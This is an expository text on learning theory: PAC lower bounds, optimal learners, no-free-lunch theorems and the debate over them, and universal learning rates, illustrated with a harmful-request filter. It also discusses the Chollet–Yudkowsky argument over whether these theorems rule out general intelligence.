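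The realizable version of the argument uses inputs that the word filter can shatter, say 1,000 of them. Together they have a probability of 4ε, and a common input with a known label has the rest. To keep the risk at ε or below, the learner must get at least three quarters of the 1,000 labels right. All 2^1,000 labellings are equally likely, so this takes about 190 bits of information about them. An example provides at most one bit, and only if it shows one of the 1,000 inputs. With ε = 0.01, this happens 4 per cent of the time, so an example provides at most 0.04 bits on average, and the learner needs about 4,700 examples.

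In the agnostic version, the 1,000 inputs are equally likely and their labels are noisy. Requests with a given word are harmful either 52 or 48 per cent of the time, and the learner has to find out which. The best filter in H picks the more common label for every word and has a risk of 0.48. Each wrong pick adds 0.04 to the risk on that word, so to come within 0.01 of the best filter the learner must again be right about three quarters of the words, which takes about 190 bits. Every request now concerns one of the uncertain words, but its label carries only about 0.0012 bits because 52 per cent is hard to tell from 48, so the learner needs about 163,000 examples. In general, when a label's probability differs from one half by an amount proportional to ε, the label carries information proportional to ε², which is why ε is squared in the agnostic bound.

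Arunachalam and de Wolf also considered examples in the form of quantum states, which can make some tasks much easier when the distribution is fixed. But if the learner has to succeed on every distribution, quantum examples reduce the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

Between a perfect filter and one that barely beats a coin, the rate changes gradually. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how. If L* is the risk of the best predictor in H, the sample complexity is, up to a constant factor,

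(d + ln(1/δ)) × (L*/ε² + 1/ε).

The two terms in the second bracket are equal when L* = ε. If the company's best filter errs on 10 per cent of requests and ε = 0.01, the first term is ten times the second, so most of the data is needed because of noise. If the best filter errs on only 0.1 per cent, with the same ε, noise adds only a tenth to the amount needed in the realizable case.

Labels can have this effect even when they are not random. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, studied tasks in which every input has one correct label but no predictor in H gets them all right. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter of the class, K, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If K is infinite, the requirement still grows as 1/ε². The opponent can spread the probability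 over so many inputs that the learner hardly ever sees one twice, and fix their labels in advance by tossing slightly biased coins. The labels then form a pattern that is too complicated for H and looks to the learner just like noise.

If K is finite, the learner can memorize labels, and for a class of small VC dimension the number of examples required falls to roughly K^(1/3)/ε. This reduction may be small. Two filters over 20 features can disagree on as many as K = 1,048,576 inputs. The cube root of K is then about 102, so at ε = 0.01 the requirement is no lower than 1/ε².

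### Learners that match the lower bound

In the realizable case, the upper and lower bounds long differed by a factor of ln(1/ε), which appears in the upper bound of Blumer and colleagues but not in the lower bound. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues listed as an open problem whether some learner could do without this factor. Better analysis of ERM could not settle this question, because for every d there are classes on which some versions of ERM need the extra factor. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) notes that every proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of H, also falls short of the optimal bound on some classes.

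An optimal learner must therefore be able to return a predictor from outside H. Steve Hanneke, building on work by Hans Simon, found the first optimal learner in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). His algorithm runs ERM on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote among the resulting predictors. Its sample complexity is of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which matches the lower bound. Kasper Green Larsen then proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that bagging, a standard method from the 1990s, is also optimal. Bagging draws random subsamples, trains a predictor on each and takes a majority vote among them.

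Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) show in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that even three voters are enough. They split the sample into three equal parts, run ERM on each and take the majority vote, which is wrong about a request only if at least two of the three filters are wrong about it. A filter trained on an unlucky part may have a risk that is too high by the logarithmic factor, but its errors affect the vote only where another filter, trained on separate data, is also wrong. They prove that the probability of this overlap is at most of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m, which removes the logarithmic factor.

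"Optimal" here means optimal up to a constant factor, and the constants are very large. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove that the risk of the vote is at most 10⁷(d + ln(1/δ))/m. For the word filter with ε = δ = 0.01, this guarantee requires about a trillion examples, while the older formula for ERM requires about 8.3 million. The newer bound would require fewer examples only at values of ε far too small to matter. In the agnostic case, Mathiasen and colleagues have a constant of 7 × 10⁸. These constants come from the methods of proof, and the learners may well do much better.

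The gap is much narrower for the expected risk. Mathiasen and colleagues build on a method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed for the realizable case. The sample and the new request together make m + 1 inputs, and if each label is hidden in turn, the method mispredicts at most d of them. The new request is equally likely to be any of the m + 1 inputs, so the expected risk is at most d/(m + 1). For the word filter, about 100,000 examples bring the expected risk down to 0.01, and the lower bound is about 18,400. But an expected risk of 0.01 is weaker than a PAC guarantee, because some samples may still lead to a much worse filter.

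AI systems contributed to several of the 2026 proofs. In June, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 could prove the majority-of-three theorem from its statement alone, though GPT-5.5 Pro helped shorten a proof that Rawal had already found. In August, Mathiasen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol their agnostic theorem with a list of hints. The hints did not cover how to prove the key lemma, but in 11 of 16 runs GPT-5.6 Sol produced an essentially correct outline of that proof and completed the remaining steps.

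*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) bounds how many examples must be kept from a sample to recover a rule that labels the whole sample correctly. Suppose a filter marks requests as harmful when two scores both fall within certain ranges, so that the harmful requests fill a rectangle. At most four harmful examples, one for each side, determine a rectangle that labels the whole sample correctly. The remaining examples can then be used to test the rule, which is why condensing a sample leads to a learning guarantee. The paper proves that for any class of VC dimension d, on the order of d² log² d examples, plus a few extra bits, are enough. The previous general bound was exponential in d. A team of AI agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon had found the proof autonomously by November. Whether a number proportional to d always suffices, as Floyd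 and Warmuth conjectured in 1995, is still open.

Another November result covers predictors that leave some inputs undecided, such as a linear filter that leaves requests close to its boundary unclassified. ERM can fail for these partial classes, but Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, constructs a different learner that reaches the usual agnostic rate of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

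All of these rates describe the number of examples needed and ignore computing time, so an algorithm that runs efficiently may need more data. For rules that join a fixed number k of "and" clauses with "or", the lower bound grows in proportion to the number of features n, but the best efficient algorithm that Ehrenfeucht and colleagues knew of in 1989 needed a sample that grows as n^k.

### When the learner may choose its questions

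The 1989 construction relies on the learner having to wait for rare inputs to turn up. A company could avoid the wait by writing the 1,000 one-word requests itself and asking an expert to label them. Valiant's original model, with its positive-only examples and its ban on false positives, allowed such questions. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, prove that even so, for any ε and δ below 1/2, the learner needs

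m ≥ (d − 1)/9,

where m limits both the number of random examples and the number of questions.

This bound no longer has the factor 1/ε, but it is still linear in d because each answer is only a yes or a no. To prove it, Hanneke and colleagues take a shattered set of 9m + 2 inputs and hide a random subset of 4m + 1 positive ones. The learner sees m random members of the subset and then asks m questions. There are at most 2^m possible sequences of answers, and the learner has one output for each. An output succeeds only if it lies inside the hidden subset and covers at least half of it, so each output can be right for only a limited number of subsets. Together, the 2^m outputs succeed for at most half of the subsets that are still possible. For d = 1,001, the learner therefore needs m to be at least 112.

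A finite VC dimension is no longer enough for learning in this model, because false positives are banned. Suppose the company wants a filter that approves safe requests and never approves a harmful one, and it assumes that at most one of the 1,048,576 feature strings is harmful. The class of filters that fit this assumption has a VC dimension of 1. An ordinary PAC learner could approve everything except a harmful string it had seen, and its risk would soon be small. But a learner that must never approve the harmful string can approve only strings it has seen among the safe examples or asked about. If every string is safe and equally common, it has to check nearly all of them. Hanneke and colleagues show that the same problem arises for linear filters on yes/no features, where no learner can succeed with a number of examples and questions polynomial in the number of features. On real-valued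 inputs, a polynomial number is enough.

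## How averaging-based no-free-lunch theorems differ

The bounds so far concern the worst case, showing that for each learner there is some distribution on which it needs a lot of data. The theorems that most people mean by "no free lunch" concern an average over all possible cases, and they show that every learner does equally well on that average. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which the first does better as targets on which the second does.

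Both results use off-training-set risk, which counts errors only on inputs that did not appear in the sample S:

L_{D∖S}(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y, given that x is not in S].

Every learner has an expected off-training-set risk of exactly 1/2 when all labellings of the domain are equally likely, every input has a nonzero probability of appearing, and the sample size m is smaller than the domain.

This follows from the pairing argument in the earlier proof, which shows that a learner is wrong about any unseen input under exactly half of all labellings. Off-training-set risk counts only unseen inputs, so its average over all labellings is 1/2 however large the sample is.

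### Three features and six labelled inputs

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features. The same example works for a small filter that checks whether a request mentions a weapon, whether it asks for instructions, and whether it comes from a new account. These features give eight possible inputs and 256 ways to label them. Suppose the company has labelled six of the inputs and all six turned out harmless. The two it has not seen are the requests that mention a weapon and ask for instructions, one from an old account and one from a new one.

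Four labellings fit the data. The off-training-set risk of a filter depends on which of them is true:

| True labels (old account, new account) | Filter marks both harmless | Filter marks both harmful | Filter marks only the new account harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless, harmless | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| harmless, harmful | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| harmful, harmless | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| harmful, harmful | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
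| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An engineer might well suspect that a weapon together with a request for instructions is dangerous, although neither is dangerous alone. That suspicion doesn't affect the theorem's average, which weights all four rows equally. The filters also have the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. Each gets both remaining inputs right in one row, both wrong in another, and one right in each of the other two. This holds whatever the labels of the other six inputs, so the tie extends to all 256 labellings.

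The result also holds when the features do not determine the label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version in which each input has its own probability of being harmful, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The result does depend on how errors are scored. Wolpert (1995) notes that under quadratic loss, the squared distance between prediction and label, learners can differ even without assumptions. For example, if the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a prediction of 1/2 always has a loss of 1/4, while a prediction of 0 has an average loss of 1/2. A learner can get the lower loss by hedging, without learning anything from the sample.

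### An average or a single bad case

The earlier theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the PAC-style theorem, is a statement about existence. The two kinds of theorem differ in several ways:

| | Averaging theorem | PAC-style theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The average over all labellings is exactly 1/2 | Some distribution gives a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 |
| Inputs that count towards risk | Only those missing from the sample | All, weighted by how often they occur |
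| Comparison of learners | All learners tie | Each learner has a bad case on which another learner succeeds |
| Sample size | Any size that leaves some input unseen; more data never helps | Any size below half the domain; larger samples can reduce the risk |
| Prior over problems | Uniform, or with similar symmetries | None |

The two kinds of theorem are easy to confuse because the PAC-style proof also averages over labellings. It does so only to find one bad case, whereas the averaging theorem is a claim about the average itself. The averaging theorem therefore matters to a company only if that average describes the problems the company may face. Belot calls such results measure-relative because they depend on how one chooses to weight each situation.

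Without the uniform prior, the averaging theorem gives a weaker result that is closer to the PAC-style one. If the average risk is 1/2, the learner has an expected off-training-set risk of 1/2 or more on at least one labelling, while a learner that always returns that labelling has zero risk on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the valid core of the theorem as the claim that no function from data to predictors does well in every situation where some other function does well.

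Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where the aim is to find an input with a high or low value instead of predicting labels. Suppose the company can train its filter with any of three settings, each either good or bad, but has time to try only two. There are eight possible combinations. Any search method that tries two different settings finds a good one in six of the eight, even if it uses the first result to choose the second setting. More generally, they proved that all search methods have the same average performance over all functions on a finite domain, provided that only distinct trials count. A method that moves towards higher values therefore finds high values no more often, on average, than one that moves towards lower values.

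Two methods with the same average performance can still differ on individual problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that one search method may beat a second by a certain margin on some problem, although the second never beats the first by as much on any problem. The second must then beat the first by smaller margins on more problems. Wolpert speculates that such differences might one day help to justify common methods.

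### The dispute over the uniform average

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law as mathematics but argue that it is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". If all labellings are equally likely, each input's label is an independent fair coin toss. However many requests the company has labelled, the next unseen one is still as likely to be harmful as harmless. Assuming that all labellings are equally likely therefore already rules out learning, which is the theorem's conclusion.

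The uniform prior implies very confident predictions, even though it may look like a neutral way to represent ignorance. A company with 20 yes/no features that adopts this prior should be more than 99.99 per cent certain that between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent of the 1,048,576 feature strings are harmful. It should also be practically certain that no short rule identifies the harmful ones. Someone who knew nothing about harmful requests would have no reason to be sure of either.

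According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert replies that anyone may choose another prior, but a different prior could just as easily favour a rival learner. People who cannot show that the true prior suits their learner therefore have no formal justification for using it. Wolpert supports this with a second theorem, which averages over priors instead of labellings and again shows that all learners perform equally well. On this view, the uniform prior is the typical case.

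The second theorem adds less than it seems to. The expected risk of a learner A under a prior P is a weighted sum,

Σ_f P(f) × (risk of A on labelling f),

so averaging it over all priors amounts to averaging the weights P(f). By symmetry, every labelling then gets the same weight. The average of all priors is the uniform prior, and the second theorem is the first one over again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the corresponding objection: anybody who doubts that all labellings deserve equal weight can equally doubt that all priors do.

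Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that Wolpert's early critics accepted too much of his argument. Rao and colleagues replied that the real world probably has strong regularities, and others proposed as a basic assumption of machine learning that problems do not arise uniformly. Wolpert had never denied this, but he asked for a formal justification, which his critics could not give without assuming the regularity they wanted to prove. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead argue that Wolpert has to justify the uniform prior, and has not done so, because his claim that all learners are equivalent is itself substantive and depends on that prior.

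They also question whether a prior over learning situations is needed at all. If it represents somebody's degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance implies a uniform prior. If it represents physical chances, someone would have to explain what process draws learning problems at random. A PAC guarantee needs no such prior because it holds for each allowed distribution separately.

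In his 2020 account, Wolpert writes that the theorems should in no sense be read as advocating a uniform distribution. He uses it as a tool for studying other distributions, and his main result is the weighted sum above, which shows that a learner performs well to the extent that its strengths match the problems that actually occur. This is common ground, but he also holds that nobody can justify cross-validation without some assumption about the prior. Cross-validation is a standard way to choose among several learners by training them on one part of the data and picking the one that makes the fewest errors on the rest. By the averaging theorem, it performs the same on average as "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one with the most errors. Wolpert agrees that no scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, but says that the assumption behind this preference is very hard to write down.

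### How a guarantee can coexist with a tie

The same puzzle arises for ERM and its opposite, anti-ERM, which picks the filter with the most errors on the sample. With m examples and a finite class H, Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive from Hoeffding's inequality that, on every distribution, the expected risk of ERM exceeds the lowest risk in H by at most

√(ln|H| / (2m)).

The expected risk of anti-ERM falls below the highest risk in H by at most the same amount. For 1,000 candidate filters and 10,000 examples, that amount is about 0.019. If the best filter has a risk of 0.05 and the worst 0.90, the expected risk is therefore at most 0.069 for ERM and at least 0.881 for anti-ERM. Yet the two tie under the averaging theorem, even though the guarantee for ERM holds on every distribution in the average.

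One suggested explanation is that the guarantee uses ordinary risk, which gives a learner credit for inputs it has seen, while the theorem uses off-training-set risk. But this difference is usually too small to matter. If the inputs in the sample have a total probability of p, the ordinary risk is p times the risk on seen inputs plus (1 − p) times the off-training-set risk. The ordinary and off-training-set risks therefore differ by at most p. With k yes/no features and all 2^k inputs equally likely, m examples cover at most a fraction

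m · 2^(−k)

of the domain. For the 20-feature filter and 10,000 examples this is less than 0.01. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the case of 40 features and fewer than a million examples, where the gap is below one in a million.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's explanation is that under the uniform prior, all the filters in H are about equally useless. Each filter's risk is the proportion of 1,048,576 coin tosses that it calls wrongly, which is almost always very close to 1/2. Averaged over all labellings, the best of any 1,000 filters chosen in advance has a risk of at least 0.498, and the worst has a risk of at most 0.502. ERM fulfils its guarantee by coming close to the best filter, and anti-ERM comes close to the worst, but the best and worst filters have nearly the same risk.

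A similar argument applies to a single distribution, without any prior. Anti-ERM can beat ERM only if the risks of all 1,000 filters lie within about 0.037 of one another, which is twice the amount in the formula. If anti-ERM does better than chance and ERM does worse, every filter in the class must be within about 0.019 of chance level. The company should then look for a better class, since neither method can find a useful filter in this one.

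Wolpert also objects that a guarantee fixes the true labelling and covers all the samples the company might have drawn, whereas the company has one sample and does not know the labelling. His 1996 paper states that a low error rate on a large sample, together with a small VC dimension, does not establish that off-training-set risk is probably low. This is correct under the uniform prior, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose one of the 1,000 filters labels 1,000 different requests without error. Under the uniform prior, the probability that any of them does so is below one in 10^298, and if it happens, the filter's expected risk on other requests is still 1/2. The company would have to attribute its success to an almost impossible coincidence. The guarantee ensures that misleading samples are rare, which is compatible with the theorem because, under the uniform prior, every sample with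 an impressively low error rate is one of those misleading samples.

Wolpert also warns that a ranking by ordinary risk need not carry over to unseen inputs, however large the domain. For example, suppose one learner repeats every label it has seen, another reverses them, and both mark everything else harmless. The first has lower ordinary risk on every labelling, but their off-training-set risks are identical. The first learner's advantage comes entirely from seen inputs, so it is at most their total probability p. An advantage of more than 2p on a given distribution cannot disappear when only unseen inputs are counted.

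### When the two kinds of risk come apart

Real traffic is uneven, so p may be much larger than m · 2^(−k). If 99 per cent of requests had the same feature string, a filter could have an ordinary risk of 0.01 and still be wrong about all the remaining requests. The company can check for this, because a sample from such traffic would contain many repeats. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) bound p using only the number of repeated inputs in the sample, with no labels and no assumption about the distribution.

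Roos and colleagues applied the bound on the difference between ordinary risk and off-training-set risk to standard datasets at 95 per cent confidence. For 4,177 abalone measurements with no repeats, the two risks differ by at most 0.038. For 32,562 census records with 25 repeats, the limit is 0.096. But for 699 breast cancer records with 236 repeats, the bound is 1, so it does not limit the difference. When repeats are few, adding the bound to any guarantee for ordinary risk gives a guarantee for off-training-set risk. Roos and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are valid but that some conclusions drawn from them are too pessimistic.

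Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, rejects off-training-set risk itself. This risk excludes inputs the learner has already seen, so the test distribution changes with each training sample, as if an adversary picked the test after looking at the data. He argues that with a fixed test distribution, the theorem would apply only if training and test inputs never overlapped, as when a network is trained on handwritten characters and tested on faces.

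Baxter is right that ordinary risk removes the exact tie between learners, but the effect is small on a large domain. With 20 features and 1,000 examples, the average risk falls from 1/2 to no less than the 0.4995 found earlier. Useful learners do better than coin tossing because real labellings are not random, which Baxter's argument leaves out.

Off-training-set risk is intuitively appealing, since generalizing usually means dealing with new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this when inputs determine their labels. When labels are noisy, they see no clear advantage in the measure, because a learner can still learn more about inputs it has already seen. For example, one harmless request from a nurse does not show how often requests with the same features come from poisoners.

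### Learners that take a class as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace much of the dispute to an assumption about what a learner is. In the theorems, a learner is a function whose only input is the sample. They call such a learner data-only. They call ERM model-dependent because, as practitioners use it, it needs both a sample and a hypothesis class. Bayesian methods are also model-dependent because they need a prior over models, and so is cross-validation when it chooses among versions of ERM that use different classes.

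Once the company has supplied its 1,000 filters, ERM with that class is a data-only learner. It has an inductive bias and fails on some distributions, as every no-free-lunch theorem requires. But ERM as a general method does not come with that bias, so we can compare how well ERM and anti-ERM use whatever class they are given. The formula above shows that ERM does better when the class contains filters of clearly different quality.

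The same goes for cross-validation. Suppose the company trains ten learners on half of its 10,000 examples and picks the one whose filter makes the fewest errors on the other half. The expected risk is then at most √(ln 10 / 10,000), or about 0.015, above that of the best of the ten. Anti-cross-validation has an expected risk within the same margin of the worst. These bounds hold on every distribution, so they do not depend on the prior that Wolpert asks for. They assume that both halves are drawn independently from the same distribution, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree could count as a bias too.

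A justification of this kind is conditional. It shows that ERM is a good way to use the company's 1,000 filters, but not that the filters were good candidates. If the engineers chose them from experience with other products, they relied on an earlier inference from data, which also required assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this leads back to the problem of induction, raised by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Past observations support predictions only if the future resembles the past, and it would be circular to infer that from past observations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to solve this problem, but they argue that machine learning does not add a new one.

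They also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inference from data needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every inference needs the same one. The company therefore only has to defend the claim that one of its 1,000 filters is good at recognising harmful requests, and evidence about requests can bear on that claim. It does not have to show that the universe in general is favourable to learning.

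The distinction does not fit every method. Nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new input according to the most similar inputs in the sample, has no obvious hypothesis class separate from the learning algorithm. In deep learning, the class of possible networks is so large that much of the bias lies in the training procedure, which makes it harder to identify the assumption the user has supplied.

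### Do the theorems rule out general intelligence?

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the averaging theorem to argue against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argued that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist and that any intelligence is specialised for particular problems, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

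Yudkowsky compares two ways of predicting coin tosses when the coin may be biased. One always gives heads a probability of 1/2, as a uniform prior over sequences requires. The other is Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After a thousand heads in a row, the estimated chance of another is 1,001/1,002 under Laplace's rule but still 1/2 under the first method. Laplace's rule has no built-in preference for heads, and a run of tails would have shifted its estimate towards tails just as quickly.

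In return, Laplace's rule does slightly worse on other sequences. Over 100 tosses, it gives the all-heads sequence a probability of 1/101, compared with about 1 in 10^30 for the fifty-fifty method. It does worst on sequences with exactly 50 heads, but still gives each of them about an eighth of the probability that the fifty-fifty method does. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the extra probability for regular sequences has to come from irregular ones, but there are so many of those that each loses little.

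Yudkowsky concludes that one learner can be more general than another in a useful sense if it does well in a wider range of the environments the real world is likely to produce. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 suits only a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule suits a coin with any fixed bias, but it can't detect that heads and tails are alternating, as a person can. Humans can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the same physical regularities hold there. Yudkowsky accepts that humans would fail in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past.

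This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem. The theorem ranks no learner above any other, so if it ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would also put human scientists on the same level as octopuses and coin tosses. It therefore cannot show that AI systems will stay below or near the human level. The PAC-style theorem cannot show this either. It implies that even a very general learner will fail on some distribution, but so will a human who learns by any fixed rule, and they may never encounter that distribution.

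Chollet also made arguments that do not rest on the theorem, such as that human intelligence depends on having a human body and growing up in a human culture. Yudkowsky disputes those on empirical grounds. He also says he is only assessing Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an intelligence explosion, which would need evidence about how quickly AI systems can improve one another.

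## What happens when the distribution is fixed and the sample grows

In the PAC-style theorem, the opponent chooses the traffic after hearing the sample size. A real company has one stream of traffic and can keep labelling more of it. It cares about its method's learning curve, which is the expected risk as a function of the sample size m for a fixed distribution D. Some methods have learning curves that fall to the lowest possible risk on every distribution, which seems to contradict the theorem.

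### Learners that succeed on every distribution

The Bayes risk is the lowest risk any predictor can have on D. It is zero if the input determines the label and may be higher if labels are noisy. A learner is universally consistent if its risk approaches the Bayes risk on every distribution as the sample grows. Nobody knew whether such a learner existed until 1977, when Charles Stone proved that the k-nearest-neighbour rule can be universally consistent. This rule gives a new input the majority label among the k most similar inputs in the sample.

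Stone's theorem requires k to grow with the sample, but more slowly than the sample does. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) shows what goes wrong if k stays at 1. Suppose every request has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, whatever its features. The best filter marks everything harmless and has a risk of 0.1. A filter that copies the label of the nearest neighbour has a risk of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, however large the sample. With three neighbours the risk is about 0.122, and with nine about 0.101, because a majority vote averages out the noise. But k must also shrink towards zero as a fraction of the sample, or the vote would include requests that have little in common with the new one.

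When labels are not noisy, even the memorizing filter from the beginning is universally consistent on the full text of requests. It can make mistakes only on texts it hasn't seen. Under any fixed distribution, we can choose a finite set of common texts so that all the others together are as rare as we like, and a growing sample eventually includes every text in that set. The probability that the next text is new therefore falls to zero. But the domain is infinite, so by the earlier corollary no sample size gives this filter a PAC guarantee.

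Both statements are true because their quantifiers come in a different order:

- No free lunch: for every learner and every m, there is a distribution on which the risk is high.
- Universal consistency: there is a learner such that, for every distribution, the risk approaches its lowest possible value as m grows.

Suppose the opponent makes K texts equally likely and labels each by coin toss. The memorizing filter then has an average risk of ½(1 − 1/K)^m after m examples. The opponent needs about 9,500 texts to keep this risk at 0.45 for a sample of 1,000. If the traffic then stays the same, the risk drops to about 0.17 after 10,000 examples and about 0.00001 after 100,000. To keep it at 0.45 for the largest sample, the opponent would have to switch to about 950,000 texts. Antos and Lugosi criticized worst-case lower bounds in 1998 because the bad distribution may differ for each sample size,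 so the bounds do not describe how the error falls on any single problem.

### A distribution that stays difficult

Universal consistency would be more useful if it came with a speed. Perhaps some learner has an expected risk of at most c/m on every distribution with a perfect predictor, where c depends on the distribution. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, ruled this out. For any learner and any sequence that falls to zero, he found a single distribution on which the learner's excess risk is above the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, strengthened "infinitely many" to "all". Let a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ … be any positive numbers that fall to zero, with a_1 at most 1/16. For every learner A there is a distribution D with a perfect predictor such that

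E[L_D(A(S))] ≥ a_m for every sample size m.

For example, if a_m = 1/(16 + log₁₀ m), the expected risk on the corresponding distribution is still at least 0.04 after a billion examples, and it cannot fall below 0.01 until m exceeds 10^84. A universally consistent learner's risk still goes to zero on this distribution, but nobody could collect enough data to bring it below 0.01.

To construct D, the opponent numbers the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, gives them decreasing probabilities p_1, p_2, p_3, …, and labels each by a coin toss. A sample of size m contains at most m different inputs, so the unseen inputs have at least as much total probability as the inputs after the m-th. The opponent chooses the p_i so that this total is at least 8a_m for every m. The learner mislabels each unseen input with probability 1/2, so its average risk is at least 4a_m.

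So far this only gives a bad labelling for each m separately, but the opponent needs one labelling that is bad for every m. The input probabilities must therefore also fall so gradually that no single unseen input contributes much to the risk. The coin tosses then average out, and the probability that the risk is below 2a_m is at most e^(−2m). These bounds sum to less than 0.16 over all sample sizes, so with probability above 0.84 the risk is at least 2a_m at every sample size. For some fixed labelling, this probability is at least as high as the average over labellings, so the expected risk at every m is at least 0.84 × 2a_m, which is more than a_m.

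The distribution in the proof is extreme, since it takes at least 44 trillion of the most common inputs to make up half the traffic. But the company cannot rule out slow learning just by finding out how its inputs are distributed. Suppose each request has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the company knows that all scores are equally likely. The opponent can cut the range into intervals of lengths p_1, p_2, p_3, … and label each interval by a coin toss. The same argument then applies, because the label of one interval gives no information about the label of another.

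Universal consistency therefore doesn't tell the company how much data is enough. The company also can't safely extrapolate its learning curve. If 95 per cent of requests come from a hundred texts and the rest from a slow distribution, the risk falls steeply at first and then hardly moves. The company can still discover that it has enough data by testing its current filter on fresh requests, but it can't predict when that will happen without an assumption about the labels.

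### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

A hypothesis class is one such assumption, and for many classes it does give a rate. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out which rates are possible in the realizable case. They use "realizable" a little more broadly than above, so that it includes distributions on which filters in H come as close as desired to zero risk without reaching it. A class is universally learnable at a rate R if some learner satisfies, on every realizable distribution and for every m,

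E[L_D(A(S))] ≤ C × R(cm),

where the positive constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They prove that every class with at least three members has one of only three optimal rates: exponential (e^(−m)), linear (1/m) or arbitrarily slow. In the last case, for every learner and every sequence that falls to zero, there is a fixed distribution on which the learner's expected risk keeps returning to at least that level.

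A learner's expected risk can fall exponentially with the sample size m on every distribution, even though its worst-case risk falls only as 1/m. In the earlier case of two filters that disagree about just one input, which has probability q, the expected risk averaged over the two filters is ½q(1 − q)^m. For q = 0.01 and m = 1,000, that is about two in ten million. But an opponent who knows m can choose q ≈ 1/m, which raises the risk to roughly 1/(2em), or about 0.0002 for this sample size. The uniform rate of order d/m describes the largest risk over all distributions at each m, and the risk on any single distribution need not follow it.

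Any finite class has an exponential rate. Suppose one of the company's 1,000 filters is perfect and the next best has a risk of ε. The chance that at least one imperfect filter classifies all m examples correctly is at most 1,000(1 − ε)^m. If ε is 0.001, about 9,900 examples are enough to find a perfect filter with 95 per cent confidence. But the company does not know ε, and if it is one in a million, the same formula gives about 9.9 million examples.

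For infinite classes, the rate depends on a game. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent announces the correct label. Some filter in H must fit this answer and all earlier ones. A Littlestone tree lays out the opponent's questions. Each node is an input, the two branches below it are the possible labels, and every path from the top must fit some filter in H. If the tree is infinite, the opponent can force a mistake in every round forever.

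Threshold filters on whole-number scores have no infinite Littlestone tree. The learner predicts "harmless" until it makes a mistake. If a request with a score of 500 turns out to be harmful, the cut-off is at most 500, so only finitely many filters remain and the learner can make only finitely many further mistakes. Classes with no infinite Littlestone tree have an exponential rate. Bousquet and colleagues achieve this rate by running the learner's strategy from the game on separate batches of the sample and taking a majority vote.

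If the scores can be any real number, the opponent can name the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might lie, contradict the learner's prediction, and repeat this forever on the half that remains. The optimal rate is then linear, although both classes have VC dimension 1. To prove that no learner does better, Bousquet and colleagues turn a random path through the tree into a fixed distribution, in which half of all requests have the first score on the path, a quarter the second, an eighth the third, and so on. A sample of m requests reaches a depth of about log₂ m, so the learner can only guess the label of the next score, which has a probability of around 1/m. For some path, the expected risk is therefore at least 1/(32m) at infinitely many sample sizes.

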